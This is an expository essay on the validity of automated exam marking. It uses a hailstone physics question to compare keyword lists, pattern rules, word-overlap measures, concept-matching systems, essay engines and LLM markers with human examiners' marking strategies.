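# Keyword Matching, Understanding and the Validity of Automated Exam Marking

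## What the concern is and how it can be tested

Automated exam marking is the use of computers to score constructed responses, which are answers that candidates write themselves, from one sentence to an essay, instead of choosing from options. Some programs use keyword matching, which awards marks for listed words or word patterns in the answer. Others weigh statistical features of the text. The newest use large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and can follow an instruction to mark an answer against a mark scheme, the document that sets out what earns marks. NCIEA (2026), a US organisation that advises states on testing, reports that LLMs now supplement the older scoring systems in large-scale assessment.

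A long-standing objection to automated marking is that it rewards vocabulary, so a candidate who has learned the expected terms is mistaken for one who understands the subject. The same objection can be made to human examiners, since someone with four hundred scripts to mark and a list of creditable points may well scan for those points.

One physics question is enough to show the difficulty. Butcher and Jordan (2010), in *A comparison of human and computer marking of short free-text student responses*, set software against six human tutors at the Open University, a British distance-learning university. In one of their seven questions a hailstone falls straight down at a steady speed, and the student has to say something about the forces acting on it. (The paper's appendix prints the question with a snowflake, but the students it quotes wrote about a hailstone.) An object keeps a constant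 velocity only when the forces on it add up to zero, so the air must push the hailstone up exactly as hard as gravity pulls it down. Here are four invented answers:

- "The forces on the hailstone are balanced."
- "Gravity and air resistance cancel out."
- "The forces on the hailstone are not balanced."
- "balanced, forces, hailstone"

The plain "balanced" answer is right, but it is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. "Balanced forces" is a stock phrase of school physics, and a student could have learned to produce it whenever a question mentions steady speed. The "cancel out" answer is at least as good, because it names both forces and implies that they oppose each other, without using the word "balanced" or the word "forces". The answer with "not" contains every word of the correct one but contradicts it, and its writer may think that a moving object needs a net push to keep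 moving. The bare list makes no claim. It might come from a student who knew the physics but was short of time, or from one who just remembered three words from the lesson.

### Two meanings of "pattern recognition"

Critics often say that automated marking "rewards pattern recognition", which can mean two things that are easily confused. One is that the software recognises patterns in text without understanding the answer. The other is that candidates earn marks by recognising which words a question calls for, without understanding what those words say about the hailstone.

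Evidence that the software lacks understanding does not prove that candidates can get by without it, though it is often treated as proof. Butcher and Jordan tested a program called OpenMark, which looks for combinations of keywords and has no knowledge of grammar. An undergraduate who was not studying computer science wrote its patterns, using real student answers as a guide. On 248 hailstone answers that had not been used to write the patterns, OpenMark agreed with the question's author 98.8% of the time. The six tutors, who presumably all knew some physics, averaged 91.9%. A marker without understanding does little harm as long as its patterns match the answers of students who understand and not those of students who don't. Whether they do depends on how students answer, so nobody can settle it by inspecting the software alone.

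A physicist who understands the subject well can still give a mark to a bare list of the right words, out of kindness or fatigue when marking at speed. People can also match words in the mechanical way usually blamed on computers. One Open University tutor, marking a question about igneous rocks, rejected "From molten rock that has cooled and solidified" because the tutor did not realise that magma, the word in the marking guidelines, means molten rock.

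### Page's stand-ins

The dispute is about sixty years old. Williamson (2024), in *Validity of Automated Scoring*, traces the first automated scoring to Ellis Page's work at the University of Connecticut in 1966. Page did not claim that the computer could read. He coined the terms "trin" and "prox" in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. A trin is a quality of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as aptness of word choice. A prox is something a computer can count that approximates a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

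At least four teachers rated each of 272 essays by American high-school students. The program, which ran on punched cards, then took 30 counts from each essay, and a regression found the weighting of those counts that best predicted the teachers' ratings. Average word length correlated with the ratings at .51, the number of commas at .34, essay length at .32 and the number of spelling errors at −.21. All 30 counts together reached .71, so they accounted for about half of the variation in the ratings. The programs largely ignored word order.

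Page's early work was mostly about style, using measures such as comma counts, and left the marking of content in subjects like history and science for later. But a keyword is also a countable proxy. It can indicate knowledge of physics, just as a comma count can indicate good prose, as long as the two remain correlated.

Page argued that if expert ratings are an acceptable goal, a program that reproduces them has met it and need not process language as people do. English teachers were mostly unpersuaded. Williamson finds that one early reply in their journals resembles the objections of the 2000s, while another was sceptical without being dismissive. The weak point in Page's argument is the assumption that expert ratings are an acceptable goal. In the experiment, the teachers' overall ratings served as the trins, so whatever swayed the teachers became part of the target. Education Week (1995),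 reporting on a later version of the program, noted that raters tend to give longer essays higher scores. Length may therefore predict ratings because raters like longer essays, and a program trained on those ratings will learn to score longer essays higher too.

### What a mark is supposed to mean

Testing specialists have a vocabulary for all this, and most of it fits the hailstone.

The construct is the knowledge or ability that a score is meant to represent. Here it is something like the understanding that steady motion goes with zero net force, but it is not clear exactly which answers show that understanding. Some students wrote that the forces are equal. The question's author had decided that this was not enough, and three of the six tutors agreed, but the other three gave the mark. The strict view is defensible because two equal forces can pull the same way, though a student who writes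 "equal" about a falling hailstone arguably has the right picture in mind. Until somebody decides whether the phrase is enough, no one can say whether a marker that credits it has made a mistake.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of the scores. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, insists that validity is a property of how people interpret and use scores, not of the test itself. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, had already described it as a matter of degree, which new findings can raise or lower. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the American testing profession's rulebook, requires separate support for each interpretation and each use. The same hailstone marks might be decent evidence that a student is keeping up with a course but poor evidence that the student is ready to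 teach physics. So nobody can judge whether marking software is valid without knowing what the marks are for. The current *Standards* date from 2014, before LLM marking. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* (Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, 2025) reports that the members of the US measurement profession who responded wanted a new edition to address AI and automation.

One of the two ways Messick says scores can go wrong is construct underrepresentation, where a score fails to reflect important parts of the construct, the thing being measured. For example, a marker that detects "forces" and "balanced" but misses the "not" between them has identified the answer's topic but not its claim. In essays, the missing parts can be larger. Aull (2024), in *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing*, cites researchers at the Educational Testing Service, a large American test maker,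 who acknowledged in 2013 that the essay-scoring systems of the time did not explicitly evaluate the soundness of reasoning, the strength of evidence or the accuracy of information. Messick also says that the way a score is added up should match the structure of the construct, which applies to mark schemes as much as to software. If understanding the hailstone example means relating the forces to the steady speed, a scheme that gives one point for each term does not match the structure of that understanding, whether a person or a machine applies it.

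Construct-irrelevant variance is the opposite fault, in which something other than the construct causes differences between scores. It can make a test too easy for some people. If the bare list earns the mark, students with a good memory for vocabulary gain an advantage unrelated to mechanics. It can also make a test too hard, as when a student who writes "cancel out" loses the mark for not using the textbook's phrase. Human marking can also have this fault. Aull reports research in which a typical rater undervalues an essay in non-standard English even when its content is equivalent to that of an essay in standard English.

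Those terms describe whole sets of scores. For a single answer, it is easier to speak of false credit, a mark given to an answer that does not show the required understanding, and false denial, a mark withheld from an answer that shows it in unexpected words. Giving a mark for the bare list or for "not balanced" would be false credit, and withholding one for "cancel out" would be false denial. Both also occur in real answers. One Open University student wrote of a "balanced force acting on the hailstone with more downward force", which contains the right words but contradicts them. Butcher and Jordan count answers like this among the hardest for any program to mark. Another student named gravity and wind resistance as the forces on the hailstone and added that "they are equal". Butcher and Jordan call that answer exemplary, but the more linguistically sophisticated of their programs could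 not match it because the word "and" disrupted its analysis of the sentence.

### The concern as an argument

In these terms, the worry about keywords is an argument with four claims. It counts against a particular use of a particular marker only if all four are true.

1. The score follows the words in an answer, whatever the answer asserts.
2. The words can occur without the understanding.
3. Real candidates write such answers often enough to matter.
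4. The resulting errors undermine the use that somebody makes of the score.

An experiment can show whether a marker's scores depend on the particular words used. In an altered-answer test, someone changes an answer in one controlled way and has it marked again. They might insert "not" into the balanced answer to see whether it loses the mark, cut the sentence down to its three main words, or replace the expected phrase with "cancel out". If the marker uses a short keyword list, reading the list works nearly as well, but an LLM has no such list. The test also works on human markers if the altered scripts are mixed in with the others.

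Anyone can type "balanced, forces, hailstone" without understanding the words. The more interesting case is a student who writes a correct, fluent sentence without knowing what it means. This can't be detected from the sentence itself, so other evidence is needed. Messick suggests asking people how they reached their answers, or having them think aloud as they work. Another method is to set a new problem. For example, the students who wrote "balanced" could be asked about the forces on a lift rising at a steady speed. If many of them reply that the cable must be pulling harder than gravity, they have learned the word without understanding the physics.

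I.Q.-style puzzles about what could fool a marker do not show how often students get credit for using the expected words without understanding. Suppose that 1,000 students answer the hailstone question and that 600 of them understand it and say so in the expected words. If 10 of the remaining 400 also use those words, and the marker credits everyone who does, then fewer than 2 in every 100 marks awarded are false credit. If 150 of them do, the figure is 1 in 5, even though the marker is the same. A large sample of real answers, read by experts who do not know what mark each one received, would settle the question.

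The sample has to come from the setting in which the marks will count, because a rate of false credit measured in practice assignments may not hold there. Contrary to what they call folklore, Butcher and Jordan report that answers combining right words with a wrong idea came from honest misunderstanding and not from attempts to beat the system. That is reassuring about students' motives, but it doesn't reduce the errors. The finding also comes from practice assignments, where students had little to gain by gaming the system. When the same university began to count some of these questions towards grades, answers were longer, more often in full sentences and more often correct, and a few ran past a hundred words.

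Whether the errors matter depends on how the marks are used. Random errors on a forty-question paper partly cancel out, but a marker that consistently gives marks for vocabulary will raise the same candidates' scores on question after question. In a pass/fail decision, the errors affect candidates near the boundary, so evidence should show how many decisions change when better marks replace the doubtful ones. Errors also matter in practice quizzes. Butcher and Jordan observed that students who are told their answer is correct do not go on to read the model answer, even when the marking is wrong, so they may never find out that they have misunderstood.

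False denial needs its own version of the argument, in which a student understands the material but doesn't use the expected words. Rules that reject certain claims to prevent false credit can also cause false denial. One such rule at the Open University rejected the claim that extrusive rocks, which form when magma cools at the surface, have larger crystals. A student then wrote, correctly, "Extrusive rocks have smaller crystals, and intrusive have larger crystals". The software found the forbidden claim in that sentence and marked the answer wrong.

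## Finding out what the marker responds to

If the student who lost a mark for writing about crystals had put the same statements in two separate sentences, Butcher and Jordan say, the Open University's software would have marked them correctly. Anyone who knew how the software parsed sentences could have predicted the mistake. Someone who knows how a marker works can tell which changes of meaning it can miss and which changes of wording it can wrongly penalise, but not how often it will do so.

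A few methods are simple enough to work through by hand. The table applies them to the four hailstone answers, using rules invented for this example. Methods that need a reference answer use "The forces on the hailstone are balanced."

| Method | "are balanced" | "cancel out" | "are not balanced" | Bare list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list: "forces" and "balanced" | Mark | No mark | Mark | Mark |
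| Same list, but no mark if "not" occurs | Mark | No mark | No mark | Mark |
| "forces", then "balanced" with at most four words between | Mark | No mark | No mark | No mark |
| Jaccard overlap (0 to 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.75 or 1 | 1 |
| TF-IDF cosine similarity (0 to 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.63 or 1 | 1 |

All of them refuse the perfectly good "cancel out".

### Keyword lists

The program splits each answer into words and checks for the listed ones. If the list requires "forces" and "balanced", the program accepts three of the four answers, including the contradiction and the bare list of words. It can miss any change of meaning that keeps both words. For example, it would also accept "The forces are balanced until it starts to fall", which gets the physics of a falling hailstone wrong.

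Adding synonyms to the list would allow "cancel out", but every synonym also allows other answers. For the Open University's question, the author accepted the statement that the upward force is equal to the downward force, but rejected "The forces are equal" as insufficient. A list that includes "equal" would give the insufficient answer the mark, while leaving the word out would deny the mark to some good answers. The author could also require "upward" and "downward", but then a student who calls the upward force air resistance would lose the mark.

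In a 2002 conference paper, *Towards Robust Computerised Marking of Free-Text Responses*, Mitchell, Russell and colleagues dismissed keyword analysis as easy to build and poor in practice. They introduced a more elaborate system, AutoMark, but one of their own examples shows that it, like a keyword list, could credit a correct word in a wrong answer. A national science test asked eleven-year-olds in England to name the process by which a solid turns into a liquid. One pupil wrote "melting = condensaition". AutoMark found "melting" and gave the mark. The human marker gave nothing, applying what examiners call the list rule, under which wrong science cancels right science in the same answer.

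A keyword list is reasonable in principle for a question like that one, because the question requires only a term, and a pupil who supplies it has shown the knowledge being tested. The hailstone question requires a statement about forces, which a list of words cannot represent.

### Rules about patterns of words

Regular expressions are a compact notation for describing strings of characters. The expression `forces.*balanced` matches any text in which "forces" comes somewhere before "balanced". It accepts both the correct hailstone answer and the one with "not". It rejects the bare list, but only because that student happened to put "balanced" first. Teachers can still use this method. According to the *Match text pattern* documentation for Numbas, an online assessment system, question writers can choose between a regular expression and an exact match.

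OpenMark works with whole words, which makes its rules easier to write. Its basic design goes back to software from Leeds University in the 1970s. OpenMark's descendant, Pattern match, is a question type that the Open University maintains for the Moodle learning platform. Moodle's *Pattern match* page lists 1,618 sites that have installed it. Jordan (2016), in *Whither e-assessment in the mathematical sciences*, traces the question type to the university's trials of free-text marking, which began in 2006.

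Each rule in this system specifies some words and how loosely to match them. The author can list synonyms, accept any ending on a stem, tolerate a wrong or missing letter, allow extra words, and either require a particular word order or accept any order. An underscore between two words requires them to appear in that order with no more than a set number of words between them, four at most. The author can also combine rules with "and", "or" and "not". The program tries the rules in turn and stops at the first match, so a rule that catches a common wrong answer has to come before the rule that would credit it.

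These controls are why Butcher and Jordan insist that OpenMark is not a "bag of words". A bag-of-words method records which words an answer contains, and perhaps how often, but ignores their order. It treats "the air pushes the hailstone" and "the hailstone pushes the air" as the same answer. An OpenMark author can distinguish them by requiring the words in sequence, but has to specify this. Moodle's *Pattern-match question type detailed documentation* describes a typical rule as one that allows misspellings, any word order and extra words. A rule written that way, such as `match_mow(forces balanced)`, is a keyword list that allows misspellings.

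The proximity control's apparent advantage over the other methods in the table is partly luck. It accepts the correct answer and rejects both the contradiction and the bare list. But the correct answer, "The forces on the hailstone are balanced", has four words between "forces" and "balanced", the most the rule allows. Adding "not" makes five, so the match fails. Adding "acting" before "on" also makes five, so the rule rejects a correct answer. The contradiction "The forces on it are not balanced" has only four and earns the mark.

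A careful author would add a rule against "not", then find that some correct answers also contain the word ("balanced, so it does not speed up") and write an exception for those. Butcher and Jordan's student programmer reached the accuracy they report with between 4 and 15 lines of rules per question. Improving accuracy further on the hailstone question took 40 lines, and each new line caught fewer answers than the one before.

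That trial led to the proximity control. One student had written of a rock "if it was not fragmental and by looking for banding", and the rules at the time could not attach the "not" to "fragmental" alone, which the new control made possible. Spelling tolerance can also let the wrong word through. Moodle's documentation gives the example of a rule for "mole" that also accepts "mule", which helps students who mistype and is harmless in a chemistry test. An option that allows extra characters anywhere in a word is riskier, since it would presumably let "unbalanced" match "balanced".

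The same documentation advises authors not to worry about students who put "it is not" in front of the right answer, because students, unlike academics trying to defeat the system, do not type deliberately wrong answers. Students may not try to trick the system, but they can still sincerely write "the forces are not balanced", and the rules have to handle such answers.

### Word overlap with a reference answer

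Overlap methods need no rules. The program scores an answer by comparing its words with those of a reference answer, and somebody chooses the pass mark.

Jaccard similarity divides the number of different words that the two answers share by the number of different words that appear in either of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Programs usually drop very common words such as "the" and "on" first. The reference answer then has three content words: "forces", "hailstone" and "balanced". The correct answer shares all three, so it scores 3/3, or 1. "Gravity and air resistance cancel out" shares none and scores 0. The bare list scores 1, because the formula doesn't use word order or grammar. The contradiction's score depends on whether the program treats "not" as a common word. If it keeps "not", the answers share three words out of four, which gives 0.75. If it drops "not", which is on many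 standard lists of common words, the contradiction scores 1.

"The forces on the hailstone are exactly balanced" also has one word that the reference lacks. It therefore scores 0.75 too, and no pass mark can accept one answer and reject the other.

TF-IDF cosine similarity refines the count by giving rare words more weight. The letters stand for term frequency, which is how often a word occurs in the answer, and inverse document frequency, which is higher for words that few answers contain. One common version multiplies the two:

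weight = (times the word occurs in the answer) × log₂(total answers / answers containing the word)

Suppose that half of all the students' answers contain "forces", half contain "hailstone", a quarter contain "balanced" and an eighth contain "not". A single occurrence of each word then weighs 1, 1, 2 and 3. In that order of words, the reference answer becomes the vector (1, 1, 2, 0) and the contradiction becomes (1, 1, 2, 3). The cosine of the angle between two vectors is the sum of their products, position by position, divided by the product of their lengths:

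(1×1 + 1×1 + 2×2 + 0×3) / (√6 × √15) = 6 / √90 ≈ 0.63

The correct answer and the bare list both score 1 again, and "cancel out" still scores 0. The contradiction drops further than under Jaccard because "not" is a rare word, not because the method detects negation. If "exactly" is as rare as "not", then "exactly balanced" also scores 0.63. If every second student writes "not", the word weighs only 1 and the contradiction's score rises to about 0.93.

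Adding a second reference answer that says "cancel out" would help if the program takes the best match. It would not help against the bare list, because a list of the words in a reference answer always matches that answer perfectly.

These measures now serve mostly as baselines. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (Zhao and Li, 2026) compared an LLM against both of them, and against answer length, on 996 school science answers. This is a sensible precaution, because a sophisticated marker that does no better than Jaccard similarity may be doing little more than counting shared words.

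### Concept matching and information extraction

In the early 2000s, several groups tried to match claims instead of words. Computers could not fully understand English at the time, so the groups borrowed information extraction, which searches a text only for particular facts.

AutoMark was one such system. The company behind it, Intelligent Assessment Technologies, later supplied the FreeText Author software that the Open University tested. AutoMark first tidied the spelling and punctuation of an answer. It then identified the main parts of each sentence, such as the subject and the verb, and compared them with a set of templates. The template for "The Earth rotates around the Sun" required "Earth" or "world" as the subject, one of five verbs of motion, and "around" or "round" the Sun. "The earth travels in space around the sun" fits. A bare list of the same words shouldn't fit, because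 it has no subject or verb, and a sentence in which the Sun travels round the Earth has the wrong subject.

The Open University's templates for the hailstone question were developed from three acceptable claims: that the forces are balanced, that the upward force equals the downward force, and that there is no resultant force. Each claim had between 9 and 13 model answers, with synonyms such as "resistive" and "frictional" for "upward". "Gravity and air resistance cancel out" would have earned the mark only if it was close enough to one of those model answers.

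Because the method depends on this foresight, its errors tend to be false denials, and Mitchell and colleagues saw many of them. One question asked why some wild flowers have a strong scent and bright petals. The mark scheme said "To attract insects", and the human markers also accepted "so the creature notice them and pollinates the flower", which no template covered. Judged against the human marks, AutoMark wrongly refused 30 of 480 answers in the first trial and wrongly credited 2. A keyword list with generous synonyms would probably have made the opposite error, crediting wrong answers.

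The Educational Testing Service (ETS) built a similar system, which Sukkarieh and Blackmore (2009) describe in *c-rater*. A person first broke the mark scheme into separate concepts, wrote sentences that expressed each one, picked out the essential words and listed alternatives for them. The program corrected the student's spelling, parsed each sentence, labelled who did what to whom, replaced pronouns with the things they referred to and reduced each word to its dictionary form. It then compared every sentence of the answer with every model sentence and estimated the probability that the student's sentence expressed the model sentence's meaning, counting 0.5 or more as a match. The program had learned to make these estimates from a thousand pairs of sentences that people had labelled as matching or not.

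Sukkarieh and Blackmore illustrate this with an example unrelated to exams. The model sentence is "Peter threw the ball", and a student writes, spelling aside, that Peter was thrown by the ball. The answer contains every essential word but reverses the roles of Peter and the ball. The program put the probability of a match at 0.37, below the threshold.

c-rater also checked whether a claim was positive in one sentence and negative in the other, so "not balanced" would have counted against a match with "balanced". The check worked on explicit negatives. Sukkarieh and Blackmore admit that their program could not see that being prevented from owning land implies not owning it. By the same token it might have stumbled over "nothing is left over to speed the hailstone up", a perfectly good way of saying that the net force is zero.

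c-rater also compared one sentence at a time, so it could miss a point that a student spread over two. "Gravity pulls it down. The air pushes it up by the same amount." Neither sentence says on its own that the forces balance. Sukkarieh and Blackmore concede that the program tended to favour long, badly written sentences over short separate ones, which is an odd thing for a science test to reward.

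### Essay engines

An essay question rarely has a short list of acceptable claims, and the engines that mark essays mostly don't look for any. They follow Page's plan from the 1960s with better measurements, and the score is still a weighted sum:

score = w₀ + w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The weights still come from human marks. *System and method for computer-based automatic essay scoring*, an early patent on ETS's e-rater engine, describes a stepwise linear regression, which adds or drops features according to how much they help predict the human score.

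ETS's *e-rater Scoring Engine* page says that the engine "doesn't have the ability to read". Its features include the rate of errors in grammar and usage, the complexity of the vocabulary, organisation and development, and a content measure that is also based on vocabulary. ETS recommends the engine for essays marked on the quality of the writing, not on whether their claims are correct. By that standard, nobody should use it for the hailstone question. If somebody did, it would hardly distinguish "are balanced" from "are not balanced", because each answer is one grammatical sentence in the same plain vocabulary. The bare list would be marked down for its missing verb.

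Feature-based scoring is still in use. *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of this English test for university applicants that began in January 2026. ETS's engines and human raters both score the written tasks, and people take over when an engine has low confidence in its score. Designers group the features under the headings of the mark scheme, and the engine learns from human scores how to weight them. In the email task, one heading is content, which the scheme describes as elaboration that supports the purpose of the message. The manual's examples of content features are the number of sentences, the coherence of the text and its similarity to the question. Under social conventions, it lists politeness indicators, such as hedge words and modal verbs like "could".

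None of those example features would detect factual errors about the situation in a long, fluent email. That may matter little in a language test, which is meant to measure command of English. Sentence count is still a stand-in for elaboration, as Page's comma counts were for style. Giving it weight means that padding could raise a score, although a padded email may lose as much for coherence as it gains for length. Finding out whether padding works would require rescoring padded emails.

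Such an engine can also give low marks to good writing that its features don't capture. For example, a count of hedge words would miss the politeness of a candidate who declines an invitation tactfully without using "might" or "perhaps".

### Language models trained on human marks

Designers usually choose the features an essay engine uses, but a newer approach lets a language model find them. The model turns a text into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that it learned to compute from a huge amount of other writing. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) explains two ways to make a marker from such a model. A developer can leave the model unchanged and use a regression to predict human marks from the embeddings.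 Or the developer can fine-tune the model by showing it marked answers and adjusting its internal weights until its output comes close to the marks. Some methods adjust only a small part added to the model.

This can solve the problem of "cancel out" without anyone writing a rule. The model was trained on many texts that use "cancel out" and "balance" in similar contexts before it was given any exam answers, so their numbers may be close enough for it to treat the two answers alike. But "balanced" and "not balanced" also turn up in similar contexts, so it may treat those alike too. A fine-tuned model can learn to separate them if the marked answers include enough contradictions that received no mark. If nearly all the students who mentioned balance got the mark, the model has few examples from which to learn the difference.

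Nobody can work out on paper what marks this method would give the four hailstone answers, because the result depends on the model and, above all, on the marked answers it was trained on. If the examiners gave bare lists the benefit of the doubt, a model that reproduces their marking well will also give those lists credit. Like Page's program, it will also pick up whatever else predicts the marks, such as the confident phrasing that strong students happen to use.

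What such a model learned for one question may not carry over to another. Casabianca and colleagues warn that a model fine-tuned for one task can perform worse on a different task than it did before any fine-tuning. A developer who reuses a marker built for a question about hailstones on one about parachutes would need to check it again from the start.

### Large language models given a mark scheme

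An LLM can mark without having seen any marked answers. The user writes a prompt containing the question, the mark scheme, the student's answer and an instruction to return a mark, perhaps with a few marked examples. The model then generates its reply piece by piece, based on everything before each piece. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each piece is.

A current model should easily tell "balanced" from "not balanced" and recognise that "cancel out" means the same as the reference answer. The bare list is harder to mark, largely because of the instructions. If the mark scheme reads "1 mark: balanced forces", the model has to guess whether a mention is enough, and so would a human examiner. A scheme that lists terms can make even a very capable reader match keywords. The wording "1 mark for stating that the forces on the hailstone balance; no mark for listing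 terms" leaves much less to guess.

Zhao and Li tried to make this kind of distinction explicit. They had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen rate each answer from 0 to 4 on five dimensions: whether it covers the required concepts, relates them correctly, gives enough reasoning, avoids contradicting the reference answer and stays on the subject. They used the average of the five ratings as the score and, in their main analysis, counted an average of 3 as correct.

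A model that judged the four hailstone answers sensibly might give "Not balanced" 4 for concepts, 4 for staying on the subject and 0 for everything else, an average of 1.6. The bare list contradicts nothing, so it might get a third 4 and average 2.4. Both would fail, as they should, and the two good answers would presumably pass. But an answer with 0 for relating the concepts correctly and 4 for everything else would average 3.2 and pass. A model that judges consistently might never give those scores, since an answer that gets the relation wrong will usually contradict the reference too. To make sure such an answer fails, the scheme would need a minimum score for relations as well as an average.

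A number labelled "relation accuracy" is still text that the model generated, and it may reflect a general impression of the answer more than a separate check. Zhao and Li found that, with all three models, this number followed the official verdicts more closely than the number for concepts did, which is mildly encouraging. They didn't test the same models with a plain request for a mark, so we can't tell from their study whether splitting the judgement into five parts improved it.

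Unlike fixed rules, an LLM can give the same answer different scores on different occasions. On repeated runs, GPT gave an answer exactly the same average score only about a third of the time, though the differences were mostly small. The marker also changes when the company behind the model updates it, even if the mark scheme stays the same.

An alternative is to have the LLM answer specific questions about each response, then use a regression to turn the answers into a mark. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) describe a system of this kind that uses GPT-5 models to mark a test of personal and professional skills. Students read about a difficult situation, such as two friends falling out over a group project, and write what they would do. The LLM looks for features that the test designers care about, such as whether the response suggests a way to manage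 the disagreement. A regression fitted to human ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 then sets each feature's weight. The developers had 26,571 rated responses.

For the hailstone, the questions to the LLM might be whether the answer states that the forces balance, whether it names both forces, and whether it connects the balance with the steady speed. Anyone can then read the weights and see, for example, that naming both forces counts for too much. The wording of the questions matters as much as the weights, because asking whether the answer *mentions* balance would again give credit to the contradiction and the bare list. The human ratings can also distort the weights. If strong students tend to mention gravity, the regression may give weight to mentioning it, whatever the student says about it.

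It is hard to tell how far LLMs have replaced the older methods. NCIEA describes LLMs as a supplement in large-scale testing, which fits with the TOEFL manual, where supervised models with named features still do the automated part of the scoring.

### Why the newer markers are harder to inspect

Casabianca and colleagues place marking methods on a continuum from fully transparent to not transparent at all. A trained person with a mark scheme is at the transparent end. The second method uses features that experts designed to represent the construct, as in the TOEFL engine. The third uses general language features, including whether certain keywords occur. The fourth predicts scores from embeddings, and the last is a prompted LLM.

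The order makes sense in terms of how much of the scoring process consists of things that a person chose and could name. Someone who finds a large weight on sentence count knows to worry that the score depends too much on the number of sentences. An embedding also consists of numbers with weights, but no single number represents "says that the forces balance". The other automated methods on the continuum are designed to predict human marks, whereas a prompted LLM has no explicit connection to those marks unless somebody has fine-tuned it on them, so even its goal is less definite. Casabianca and colleagues conclude that users of prompted LLMs need to collect more evidence than users of the older engines do.

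Some tools highlight the words that most influenced a score, so a teacher might learn that "balanced" mattered a great deal in the hailstone answer. But the word would matter whether the answer was marked with a keyword list or by a physicist, so highlighting it doesn't show whether the marker understood the answer. Casabianca and colleagues caution that such explanations are not always useful and need to be checked themselves.

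The transparent end of the continuum deserves some suspicion too. Yaneva and von Davier, in *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment* (2023), call the newer scoring models black boxes but also ask whether human marks are any easier to interpret. Nobody could have told from the marks alone that an Open University tutor didn't know what magma was. Butcher and Jordan compared that tutor's marks with other people's and contacted the tutors afterwards about puzzling decisions. Hand-written rules, which don't appear on the continuum, are fully open to inspection, but few people could read 40 lines of hailstone rules and predict how the next answer would be marked.

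Secrecy can make it hard to find out how an automated marker works, even if its method is simple. In Texas, an automated engine first scores the written answers in state school tests, including those in biology and history, and the Texas Education Agency sends at least a quarter of them on to people. According to Hays Free Press' *STAAR written answers to be graded by computer*, the agency says that the engine uses features of writing quality and "response meaning". ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts*, a guide from a regional education office, adds that the engine flags answers that are too short, repeat themselves, mostly copy the source material or contain ideas it doesn't recognise. A bare list would probably be flagged as too short. A correct answer in unexpected words might be flagged as an unrecognised idea, which would at least give it a chance of reaching a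 person. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* report says that the engine did badly on the answers it flagged as doubtful, which suggests that the answers sent to people were the ones that needed human marking.

A school couldn't learn from any of this what the engine does with "not balanced". Lori Rapp, the superintendent of schools in Lewisville, told The Texas Tribune (2024) that districts had not seen in enough detail how the program works. Her district had a "drastic increase" in zeroes on written answers when the state first used the system in December 2023, and she couldn't determine whether the engine or the question had caused it. The state agency pointed to other factors behind a similar rise across Texas. If people had marked a sample of the zeroes again without seeing the engine's scores, the results would have helped to separate these explanations,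 provided that their marks were more trustworthy than the engine's.

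## Checking the human marks used as the standard

Many marking systems learn from human marks, and developers test almost all systems against them. If the human markers were also looking for key terms, a system could agree with them closely and still reward key terms rather than understanding.

Human examiners mostly know their subject, but they work under pressure. Elliott's *Marking time* studied examiners of history and English A-levels, which students in England usually take at 18. A typical examiner received 120 to 250 scripts and had as little as eight days to mark them in the winter session. Even 120 scripts in eight days is 15 a day, and most of the examiners were also working as teachers. The great majority of scripts had only one marker.

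### Five ways to mark an answer

Suto and Greatorex (2006), in *A cognitive psychological exploration of the GCSE marking process*, studied how six experienced examiners in each of two subjects marked GCSE scripts, written by pupils of about 16. The mathematics paper had a points-based mark scheme, which lists what earns each mark, and the business studies paper had a levels-based one, which describes grades of quality. All six examiners in a subject marked the same scripts. They marked three batches in silence to get used to the paper, then thought aloud while marking five more scripts, voicing everything they would normally say to themselves. The researchers interviewed them afterwards and identified five marking strategies.

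| Strategy | What the examiner does | Attention to meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Compares a letter, number or single word in a set place with the mark scheme | None |
| Scanning | Searches the whole answer space for one detail | None for a word or number, some for a phrase or a step of working |
| Evaluating | Judges whether the answer is true and accurate, using the scheme, subject knowledge and experience | Full |
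| Scrutinising | Tries to reconstruct the candidate's reasoning when an answer is wrong or unexpected | Full, often with re-reading |
| No response | Checks that a blank space really is blank | None |

The marking strategies called "matching" and "no response", and the simpler kind of "scanning", need only a glance at the surface of the answer. One business studies examiner was looking for a name and explained that "as soon as I see 'Rea Aitkin, chairman', it's two marks." A program with that name on its list would also have given two marks. Another candidate unexpectedly named Miss Singh, the finance director, as a decision-maker. The examiner reasoned that finance directors do sometimes influence decisions, looked for a reason in the answer, found one and gave two marks. A keyword-matching program would have rejected that answer unless the person who wrote its list had anticipated Miss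 Singh.

An examiner who scans hailstone answers for "balanced" could easily credit "The forces on the hailstone are not balanced". The same examiner would pause at "Gravity and air resistance cancel out", because the expected word is missing, and would probably give it the mark after a closer look. Examiners scrutinise answers that look wrong or unfamiliar, but they have little reason to reread one that contains the right words. Hurried human marking may therefore wrongly credit more answers than it wrongly rejects, whereas AutoMark's templates did the opposite. A closer look doesn't always help, though, as when the Open University tutor rejected "molten rock".

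A study of twelve examiners can show that these strategies exist, but not how often examiners use each one or how many marks are wrong as a result. Suto and Greatorex point out that thinking aloud can interfere with the thinking, for instance by slowing it down. Examiners talking into a recorder may well be more careful than they are when marking at home.

### Whether examiners take more shortcuts as they go on

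Several examiners worried that some colleagues switch to quick judgements on a question before they are ready. Psychologists describe a similar change as people become expert at something. A chess master can see at a glance how strong a position is, while a beginner has to work it out. If marking is like chess, we would expect examiners to do more matching and less scrutinising as they get through their scripts.

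One of the two researchers later tested this prediction by sending a questionnaire to all 69 examiners who had marked five international GCSE papers in late 2005. The 50 who replied estimated how often they had used each strategy at four stages. The first stage was before the meeting where examiners agree how to apply the mark scheme, and the last was the later part of their marking.

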